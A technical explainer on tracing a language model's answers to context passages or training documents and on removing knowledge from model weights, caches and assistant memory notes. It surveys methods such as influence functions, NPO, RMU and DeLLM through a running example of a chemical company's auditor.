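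*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method whose number of computations does not grow with the length of the prompt. The method gives each passage a setting between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed) and applies it inside the model's attention computation. This makes the log-probability of the answer a smooth function of the settings. A Taylor series can approximate this function from its slope, curvature and higher derivatives at the point where every passage is present.

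Running the computation backwards gives the slopes for all passages at once. There are far too many of the higher terms to compute one by one, so the software estimates them from random combinations of the settings, called sketches. It then removes the passages with the least certain estimates one at a time and measures the effect exactly. For an error of about ε, the method needs on the order of

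√log(1/ε) / ε

computations, so halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work. Liaw and colleagues proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the higher terms shrink quickly. Specifically, for every positive number B, the size of the r-th term must be at most α(B)/B^r, where α(B) does not depend on r. Liaw and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion weights on a prompt with 12 passages, after setting aside the passage that contained the answer, and found that the first four terms did shrink. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing the 12 passages directly might have been faster.

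AttriBoT and the sketching method both approximate leave-one-out scores, so if the K-20 line is in the window twice, they will give both copies a score near zero, as the exact calculation does.

All these methods use the probability of a fixed answer. The company can compute this for a model it runs itself, but a commercial service may not report it. Sketching also needs access to the model's internal computation. If a service returns only text, the auditor can still remove or change a passage, ask again and compare the answers.

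### From an answer to a training document

If the knowledge is in the weights, there is no passage to remove from the window. The equivalent experiment is to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and ask the same question. Influence functions estimate the result without the retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

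I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

Here z is a training document, z′ is the question with its answer, and θ* stands for the trained weights. The gradient ∇L(θ*, z) has one number for each weight, showing how the loss on the document changes when that weight increases slightly. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more likely also makes the answer more likely.

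H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Where the loss curves sharply, moving a weight would raise the loss on the other training documents, so one document can't shift that weight far. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of such weights on the score. A positive score means the answer would become less likely without the document.

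Suppose a model has only two weights. The document's gradient is (2, 1), the answer's gradient is (1, 3), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The score is 2 × 1 / 4 + 1 × 3 / 1 = 3.5. Without the Hessian it would be 5, because the formula would not reduce the first weight's contribution to account for its higher curvature.

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method compresses the gradients or approximates H. GradSim leaves H out. TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of the training documents and questions, and K-FAC splits it into smaller tables for each layer.

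The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. Retraining on the same documents can change an answer by chance, which makes the effect the formula is meant to estimate harder to isolate. Scores for single documents can also miss the effect of a group. If the company trained its model on a hundred rewrites of the K-20 data sheet, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

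### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Fact tracing means finding the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact. *TRAK* (2023) applied an influence method to an early fact-tracing benchmark. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that this benchmark offered only about 300 wrong candidates per fact. When they repeated the test with 19.6 million candidate sentences, the method's score fell from 0.40 to 0.001. A score of 1 would mean that the method always ranked a correct sentence first.

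Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to work at this scale. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, then searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. To compare TrackStar with BM25, the keyword search, they checked whether each method's top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also measured how much the probability of the fact rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on one of those ten passages.

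| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top result was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. For a Dutch writer's native language, it was a passage saying the writer was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could guess the language. Many other passages mentioned only one of the two names in a fact. The difference between passages that state a fact and passages that affect the model narrowed as models became larger and were trained for longer, but it did not disappear.

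The extra training step is an imperfect test of a passage's influence because it measures only what the finished model can still learn from the passage. A model that already learned a fact from that passage may have little left to learn from it.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods by retraining. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that contained both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For rarer names, they also removed sentences with only one part. They then looked at the facts the model learned only from the full text. Among the ten sentences K-FAC ranked as most influential, 19% contained both parts of the fact and 66% contained only one.

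Influence methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top results contained the same construction. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, also found that removing high-scoring sentences harmed a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. Influence scores therefore carry information about training, but an auditor can't treat the top-ranked document as the source of a fact. Both experiments used small models, so the scores may be better or worse for models as large as current ones.

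Checking influence scores takes a lot of computation. The retraining by Dai, Zhou and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of chip time. Calculating the scores can also take a lot of storage, and Chang and colleagues' index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. Newer work aims to reduce the resources needed. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library for running these methods on large models, and *Influcoder* (2026) trains a separate encoder to imitate rankings based on gradients. Both still need the training data, and the gradients come from the model's weights.

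Gunn's 2026 sketching method, on which Liaw and colleagues based theirs, predicts what would happen if any of k chosen groups of documents were missing from the training data. It needs roughly log(k)/ε² training runs for an error of ε. Because it handles whole groups, it could treat a data sheet and its hundred rewrites as one item. It too makes a stability assumption, and only someone who can train the model repeatedly can use it.

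### Matching the words

A much simpler question is whether parts of an answer appear word for word in the training data. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that checks this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds to check a 450-token answer.

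The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted in advance by the alphabetical order of the words that follow. For each position in the answer, one lookup finds the longest stretch that also appears in the training text. The tool keeps the stretches made of the rarest tokens, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them with BM25. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool displayed web pages with the same words.

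A matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause or as supporting evidence. The search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests this on code with changed names. Each changed name broke a match, and for stretches longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

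The matches may also be in the wrong part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's judgments on moral questions and found 86% of the matching tokens in the reasoning before the judgment and about 1% in the judgment itself. The judgment's share was bound to be small because a judgment is only a few words long. But a curing temperature is also short, and "62 °C" must appear in many documents that have nothing to do with K-20.

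### What the company's auditor could establish

What the auditor can find out depends partly on what the company and the model's developer will hand over:

| Method | What it needs | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt log | The software that builds the prompt | Text the model could read |
| Planting probe | Permission to alter passages and ask again | Whether citations follow stray words |
| ContextCite, AttriBoT | The probability of a fixed answer | Text in the window that made the answer likely |
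| Sketching the context | The weights | Estimated effect of removing each passage |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | Training documents that may have made the answer likely |
| OLMoTrace | The full training data | Training documents with the same words |

With retrieval, the auditor first checks the log to confirm that the data sheet was in the window, then asks the question with no passages. If the model can't give the temperature, the weights alone did not supply it. The auditor then tries the test with 71, changing the figure first in every passage that contains it and then in one passage at a time, to see which ones affect the answer.

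The case is harder if the model answers 62 without any passages and 71 with the altered ones. The weights and the sheet both supply 62, like the two copies of the K-20 line, so removing the sheet doesn't change the answer. Context attribution therefore gives the sheet a score near zero, even though the model would have followed a different figure if the sheet had contained one. No test can determine which of the two "really" produced the original answer. But the auditor can report that correcting the sheet would change the answer, which is probably what the company and its regulator need to know.

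The same tests work for the folder of 150 documents in the context window, but they cost more. Removing each document in turn and asking the question again would cost about $38 at about 25 cents per question, or less with caching. If the company uses a Cartridge of the folder instead, it would have to make a new Cartridge without the data sheet and compare the answers.

With a fine-tuned model, the auditor can first switch off the adapter or, if the company changed all the weights, put the same question to the original model. If the correct answer disappears, it came from the company's training data. A keyword search of the archive then lists the documents that mention both K-20 and 62 °C. If there is only one, it is almost certainly the source, although the auditor has found it by elimination and not by tracing the answer through the weights.

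If there are several candidates, the company can leave one out, along with all its rewrites, and train again, provided it recorded which document each synthetic text came from. For the 14-billion-weight model, two passes over the remaining text would take about 72 hours on one H100 chip at full rated speed and cost nearly $280. In practice, both figures would be several times higher. The auditor would also want repeated runs to rule out chance differences. The company could afford this for a disputed safety figure, but testing all 5,000 documents this way would cost at least $1.4 million.

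If the answer was already in the original model's weights, the auditor can't trace it through the company's records. They would need the developer's training data, which is usually secret. With an OLMo model, the auditor could search that data and find pages that give the same figure, but still could not tell which of them the model had learned it from.

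## Removing knowledge from weights

Suppose the client asks the chemical company to erase her record. An employee can delete the file from the server and its passages from the document store. But last spring's adapter may have learned her address, and no single part of the adapter holds only that address. Machine unlearning is the removal of such knowledge from a trained model. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, here the client's record, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay.

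### What counts as removed

An unlearned model should behave like a model that never saw the forget set. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, write this as

U(M, D, D_e) ≃ A(D \ D_e).

Here D is the full training data, D_e is the part to erase, and A is the training procedure, so the right-hand side is a new model trained on everything else. On the left, the unlearning method U starts from the finished model M. The two models should give the same answers, but their weights don't have to match, because training is random enough that even two runs on the same data end with different weights.

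A model can meet this standard and still answer some questions about the client correctly. If meeting minutes in the retain set include her employer's name, the retrained model will be able to give it too. An unlearned model that got every question about her wrong, including the ones anybody could guess, would not behave like the retrained one.

Developers can't remove a person's record from a model just by reversing the training steps that used it. Each step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced, so everything the model learned after training on the record depends slightly on it.

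### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining without the forget set meets the standard by definition, but nobody will repeat all of a large model's pretraining to fulfill one person's request.

The company is in a better position, because it only has to repeat its own fine-tuning without the client's record and its rewrites. For the 14-billion-weight model, that would cost nearly $280 if the hardware ran at its full rated speed, and several times as much in practice. Checking whether an approximate removal method had worked could easily cost more. But the company has to know which other documents mention the client.

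A method called SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, makes retraining cheaper:

1. The software splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. To answer a question, it combines the outputs of all the models.
3. When somebody asks for a deletion, it retrains only the model whose shard contained the record.
4. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before the record came in.

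With 20 shards, one deletion costs the company at most a twentieth of a full run, or about $14. The saving shrinks if many requests arrive together. K requests that fall at random on S shards affect, on average, a share of them equal to

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K,

so 20 requests would affect about 64% of the 20 shards. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the archive, and the company has to run all 20 for every answer. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. That is true of pretraining, but not of a fine-tuning run that costs a few hundred dollars.

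### Changing the finished model

Approximate methods fine-tune the finished model for a short time. Most of them minimise a sum of two terms, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives as

L_forget(θ; forget set) + λ · L_retain(θ; retain set).

The first term is small when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, the second is small when it has kept the rest, and λ sets how much the second counts.

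The simplest version is gradient ascent with a retain loss:

L(θ) = −L(forget set) + λ · L(retain set).

Both terms use the ordinary next-token loss. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the client's record, while the second term keeps the loss low on everything else.

But the first term has no lower limit. The loss on a token is −log p, which grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. The push on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the model gives the client's street name a probability of 50%, and 0.999 when the probability is 0.1%. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score fastest when there is almost nothing left to forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, forgetting peaked after six training steps and then rapidly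 got worse. Models trained this way often end up writing gibberish.

Their own method, NPO, replaces the first term with

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), where r = P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x).

P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer y when asked question x, and P_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model gave it. This loss can't fall below zero. Its push on the weights equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

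w = 2r^β / (r^β + 1).

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods match. With β = 0.1, a common setting, w falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a 20-token answer this drop makes each token only about three times less likely.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Under NPO, the weights therefore move more and more slowly but never stop.

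Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal values instead of its predictions. It minimises

average of ‖h_θ(x_f) − c · u‖² + α · average of ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖².

For a text x, h_θ(x) is the current output of one chosen layer, and h_ref(x) is that layer's output in the original model. On texts x_f from the forget set, the first term pulls the layer's output towards c · u, a random direction u multiplied by a fixed number c, so that later layers receive nothing useful. The second term keeps the output unchanged on ordinary texts x_r.

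*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) first presented this method under the name CUT. The early version used a direction calculated as the difference between the model's internal values for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it. In both versions, the developer needs only a collection of texts on the subject, not a list of the facts to remove, so the method is better suited to removing knowledge of a hazardous field than a single client's record.

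### TOFU and its p-value

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because these authors are invented, they could not have been in any model's pretraining data. A researcher can therefore fine-tune one model on all of them and another on all but a few, then test whether unlearning those few makes the first model resemble the second. The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.

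For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(right answer, reworded)^(1/length).

The exponents convert the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If that figure is 0.6 for the right answer and averages 0.15 for the wrong ones, R is 0.25. If the figures for right and wrong answers are similar, R is about 1.

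A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained one. It finds D, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. With n questions, the p-value is approximately

2 · exp(−n · D²),

as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) points out. TOFU calls this p-value the forget quality, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass.

Passing therefore depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions about two authors, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40, which passes easily. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the same gap gives a p-value of 0.0000002. If the company wrote 20 questions about its client, a gap of up to about 0.43 would pass. A pass means that the test didn't detect a difference, and a test with few questions can miss a large difference.

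*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result also depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original or the reworded answers. The test needs a retrained model for comparison, which companies use approximate methods to avoid training.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in January 2024 passed even the two-author task with its other abilities intact. Later that year, NPO with a retain loss passed the 20-author task and kept most of its other abilities, which no other method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues managed. (Zhao and colleagues have since run TOFU on their model that looks facts up in a database.)

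### MUSE and the traces of a deletion

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They reasoned that a person who requests a deletion wants the model not to repeat the text, to be unable to answer questions about it, and to show no sign of having trained on it. The company that runs the model wants it to keep its other abilities, even when the forget set is large or requests keep coming.

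To look for signs of past training, a tester measures how well the model predicts the deleted texts and compares this with similar texts it has never seen. The outcome is a number called the AUC. At about 0.5 the tester can't tell the two groups apart. In this set-up, a value near 0 means that the deleted texts still look familiar to the model, and a value near 1 means that they look stranger than unseen text. The privacy score is

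(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

An AUC of 0.97 against 0.47 for the retrained model gives +106%. Lee and colleagues counted scores between −5% and +5% as acceptable. The other columns in this table of results for the news articles are scores from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording with the correct text:

| Model | Repeating deleted text | Questions on deleted articles | Privacy score | Questions on retained articles |
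|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | +5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | +24.4% | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it was not trained on, so a score of 0 indicates damage rather than thorough forgetting. Gradient ascent comes closest to an acceptable privacy score, but it leaves the model unable to answer anything. With a retain loss, both methods made the deleted articles less predictable to the model than unseen ones. Somebody who measured this difference for the client's record could conclude that she had been a client and had asked for her data to be deleted.

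Scores on the retained articles fell further as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. They also fell when Lee and colleagues deleted four sets of articles one after another. The company would have the same problem if a few clients a year asked for deletion and it edited the same model each time.

### WMDP and hazardous subjects

Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, on which random guessing would score 25%. The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and experts removed the most sensitive ones.

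CUT lowered the biology score of a 7-billion-weight model from 65.5% to 29.3% and its computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

A low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped using it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's internal values, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would recover the answers also failed, though it covered just one question from each of two subjects. Both results suggested that the knowledge was gone, but later that year Nathaniel Li, the benchmark's first author, and a partly different team recovered hazardous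 information from RMU models with hand-written prompts.

### Removed or only hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Suppose the forgotten fact is that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be different in any predictable way. In symbols,

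I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. At zero, even somebody who could study every weight would have to guess.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test. They chose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the dates of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so if it gets them right, they were still in the weights after unlearning.

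Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

They tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The rate often stayed high even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities. Unlearning seems to have taught the model not to give answers of a certain kind, and retraining on some of the facts undid this for the others too.

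Deeb and Roger got different results for invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning. RMU again only hid the birthdays, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was under 35%. That is almost no real recovery, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that had never seen the birthdays still got up to 31% right after the same retraining.

This result is mildly encouraging for the company, which also added its knowledge by fine-tuning. But it comes from one experiment with one kind of fact, and the company trained its model on about a hundred rewrites of every document. The result also means that TOFU and MUSE, which both add the forget set by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look easier than it is for pretrained knowledge.

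A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest.

Unlearned knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Engineers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of quantisation on models after unlearning with methods designed to preserve other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight. These methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3.

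Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Łucki and colleagues reported in 2024 that training an RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects restored most of the knowledge it had seemed to lose. So a company that removes a client's record from a model would have to repeat its tests after training the model on new data sheets, and again after quantising it.

### How newer methods do

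These weaknesses persist. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a review of work up to mid-2026, distinguishes a model that has stopped expressing some knowledge, one whose internal traces of it are weaker, and one equivalent to a model trained without it. None of the kinds of method reviewed achieves equivalence. In June, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from a model with 1 billion weights. Fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning on part of the books reversed the removal.

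Some newer work leaves the weights unchanged. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) presents a method called ARIA, which monitors the model's internal state as it writes and intervenes when the text approaches a forbidden subject. Under three kinds of attack, the paper's measure of forgetting changed by less than 1%. That may be good enough for a service the company runs itself. But the client's address is still in the weights, and someone with a copy of the model could presumably run it without ARIA.

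### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it, one remedy is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one, then discard the unlearned model's weights. This is distillation, the technique behind Cartridges. The hidden knowledge doesn't appear in the unlearned model's outputs, so the new model has little chance to learn it.

Bruce Lee and colleagues tested this in 2025. In the version that uses less computing, the student is a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly scrambled by random noise. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to recover its other abilities. On small models trained for language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computing that retraining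 required.

Even with a saving of 20 to 40%, the process is still very expensive for a frontier model. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to find every hazardous document in the pretraining data, because a small labelled sample is enough to apply unlearning to the teacher. The company knows exactly which documents to leave out, so it would gain little over retraining.

### Models built with removable parts

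Another approach is to decide before training where removable knowledge will go. In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues introduced Memorization Sinks. Some units in each layer, called the backbone, are active for every text. The rest are "sinks", and only a few of them are active for any one text.

Information found in only one text tends to end up in that text's sinks. The backbone receives the same training signal, but every other text also changes it, so it learns a rare fact more slowly than the sinks do. Once the sinks have learned the fact, the loss is already low, and further training does little to store it in the backbone as well. The backbone still learns what many texts have in common, because those texts keep reinforcing it.

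This first design did not record which sinks belonged to which source, so nobody could switch off one source. The 2026 design, called NULLs, adds that link. Each layer computes

output = W · (h ⊙ m(s)),

where h holds the values of the layer's units, W is a weight matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The mask m(s) is a list of ones and zeros for the source s. It is 1 for all the backbone units and for a few sinks that a random number generator picks, using the source's name as its starting point. To remove a source, the software stops applying its mask.

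Ghosal and colleagues trained such a model on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 backbone units and 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks active per article. When they replaced an article's mask with that of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article. It kept the facts that other articles shared and closely matched a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the unique ones. On four standard tests, the new design averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

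In a second experiment, which used the Harry Potter books as one source, the model with that mask turned off relearned the books no faster than a model that had never been trained on them.

But switching off a mask doesn't erase anything, because anyone who has the weights and knows the source's name can switch it on again. The developer can permanently set the weights of an article's sinks to zero, but other articles use the same sinks. With 100 of 8,000 sinks active at a time, each is used by one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles. After 80 permanent deletions, about 63% of the sinks would be gone, along with much of what the model had learned from articles nobody had asked to remove. Ghosal and colleagues tested only reversible removal.

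The company would also have to decide what counts as a source before it trains the model. If each document is a source and the client's address appears in her record, an invoice and some minutes, the address is shared between sources and may be stored in the backbone, where no mask can remove it. Making each client a source would solve that, but then the company couldn't delete a single document about a client. When an engineer asks a question, the software must also choose the right mask, whereas in the experiments the researchers supplied it. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

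*Designing to Forget* (Zheng, Tai and Yeh, 2026) describes image models that use their stored training examples each time they make a prediction. Deleting an example from the store removes most of its influence without changing the weights. Such a model keeps part of its knowledge in something close to a document store.

### Facts the model can work out again

In 2024, Cooper and colleagues argued that even perfect unlearning would not be enough to control what a model produces. A generative model can combine what it learned from other sources into something very close to the deleted material. A user can also put the deleted information back through the context window. Removing data therefore can't provide the guarantee about outputs that people who ask for unlearning often want.

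One possible answer is that the objection sets a higher standard than unlearning is meant to meet. Some facts in the Wikipedia experiment appeared in only one article, yet the model retrained without that article still got them right, apparently by inference. Ghosal and colleagues count it as a success when their own model keeps such facts. On this view, the company owes the client a model that her record did not influence, even if that model can still guess where she works.

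*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a fact isn't forgotten while the model can still deduce it. Its method maps the chains of related facts that lead to the deleted one, then finds the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every chain, and unlearns those too. This makes forgetting more thorough, but at some point it conflicts with the retain set. If the model can deduce the client's address from her employer's address and the fact that she works there, one of those two facts must be unlearned, although neither may come from her record.

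Li and colleagues present unlearning hazardous knowledge as one safeguard among several. A developer could offer the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved researchers. Deeb and Roger accept that making the knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, even without removing it completely, but they warn that testers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach.

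Retraining without the client's record therefore does what she asked, even if the model can still make a good guess about her. But leaving out the process report achieves much less if the model can work out the dangerous steps from the chemistry it learned in pretraining.

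## Removing knowledge stored outside the weights

The chemical company also holds the client's record as ordinary text, which is much easier to erase than anything in the weights. Deleting the client's file removes that copy completely and changes no other document. Other copies remain, though, and a model that learned the client's address in training can still give it when the search finds nothing.

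### The client's record, copy by copy

If the record is of average length, the company may have to deal with all of these:

| Copy | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| File on the server | Delete it |
| 14 chunks and their embeddings | Delete them and rebuild the index |
| Stored answers and KV caches | Clear those that used the record |
| Chat histories and prompt logs | Find every place where the record's text appears |
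| Notes and summaries by the assistant | Find those written from the record, then delete or rewrite them |
| Backups | Overwrite them, or wait until they expire |
| Last spring's adapter | Train it again without the record |
| A Cartridge that includes the record | Make it again without the record |

Even the first two rows take some care. A database usually marks the space of a deleted row as free, and the old text stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. Many vector indexes use a method called HNSW, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours so that a search can move along the links. Removing an embedding would break some of these links, so the software often keeps it and only hides it from the results.

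*Ghost Vectors* (2026) measured what such a "soft" deletion changes. Searches averaged 672.7 comparisons both before and after the deletion, so the search still used the hidden embeddings. A trained network can also turn these embeddings back into approximate text. One step of this reconstruction took about 31 milliseconds per record and gave nearly the best quality the method could reach.

An auditor wants the company's prompt log to include the passages the model read, but then every question about the client adds another copy of her record. If the log holds only document names and version numbers, the text stays in one place, and after a deletion the log points to a version that no longer exists. The auditor can then confirm that the assistant used her record in March, but can't read what the record contained.

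### Notes that the assistant writes

Many assistants keep notes between conversations. After each new message, the open-source memory program mem0 searches its existing notes and shows a language model the related ones and the last ten messages. The model uses these to write new notes or update old ones, so later notes draw on earlier ones. mem0 then stores the notes with their embeddings.

Suppose a sales assistant pastes a client's record into a chat. That evening the software writes a summary of the day's calls that includes the client's new address, and on Friday it uses the summary to write a profile of customers in the client's region. Deleting the pasted message does not change the summary or the profile.

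Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested how often this happens. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a Qwen model with 7 billion weights write the notes. It copied 60 of the secrets exactly into the notes. After an ordinary deletion of the messages, an attacker with all the files could recover something about 70 of the 71, even if only that a door code existed.

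They also tested mem0 itself with six messages that included three secrets. After they searched for notes on each secret and deleted every match, no remaining note mentioned any of the secrets. But all three were still in the files, partly because mem0 keeps a history of its notes that includes the text of deleted ones.

Commercial assistants have the same difficulty. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. A later reply still used the fact because it was in the chat history. Gemini let the user delete single messages, but its other replies still revealed that the user lived in Paris.

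Asking a model to forget information is not a substitute for deleting it. Ohrimenko gave GPT-5-nano a whole conversation and told it to remove anything the user asked it to. It still answered 98.5% of the questions about facts the user had asked it to forget. On a second set of facts, accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the requests, perhaps because each request repeated the fact.

Some memory systems rank notes lower when nobody uses them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that this does not satisfy a deletion request, because the right query can still retrieve those notes.

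### Keeping track of derived copies

The company could search its notes for text similar to the client's record, but a note can imply her address without stating it, as a reminder to send her samples by the harbour ferry might. Ohrimenko tried deleting every message whose cosine similarity to the unwanted fact was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the model still answered 9% of the questions about unwanted facts, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. A threshold of 0.1 removed almost all the unwanted facts but cut accuracy on the others to 26%.

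Her own system, DeLLM, records which messages were in the context window when the model wrote each reply. To delete a message m, the software removes the set

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context.

DeLLM deletes the message, the replies generated with that message in context, the replies generated with those replies in context, and so on. If every reply has the previous one in its context, as in most chatbots, deleting one message deletes the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen by similarity. After deletion, GPT-5-nano correctly answered 2.5% of the questions about the deleted facts, close to the 1.7% it got by guessing. It still correctly answered every question about the other facts.

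The smaller context lowers accuracy. On questions about long conversations between two people, GPT-4.1-nano scored 79% with DeLLM and 84% with the whole conversation in its window. DeLLM also can't trace copies that people make. If a colleague retypes the client's address in another chat, nothing links the new message to the old one.

Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, combines this kind of record with encryption. It encrypts each message and note with its own key, so destroying a key makes that text unreadable in every copy, including backups that the company can't overwrite.

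The keys for messages come from a tree of seeds. Hashing a master seed gives two seeds, hashing each of those gives two more, and so on until every message has its own. To delete one of eight messages, the software throws away the master seed and keeps three others, which cover the four messages in the other half of the tree, the two in the other quarter of the same half, and the neighbouring message. From these it can recompute the seven remaining keys but not the deleted one.

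The key for a note is

k = H(k₁, …, k_m, s),

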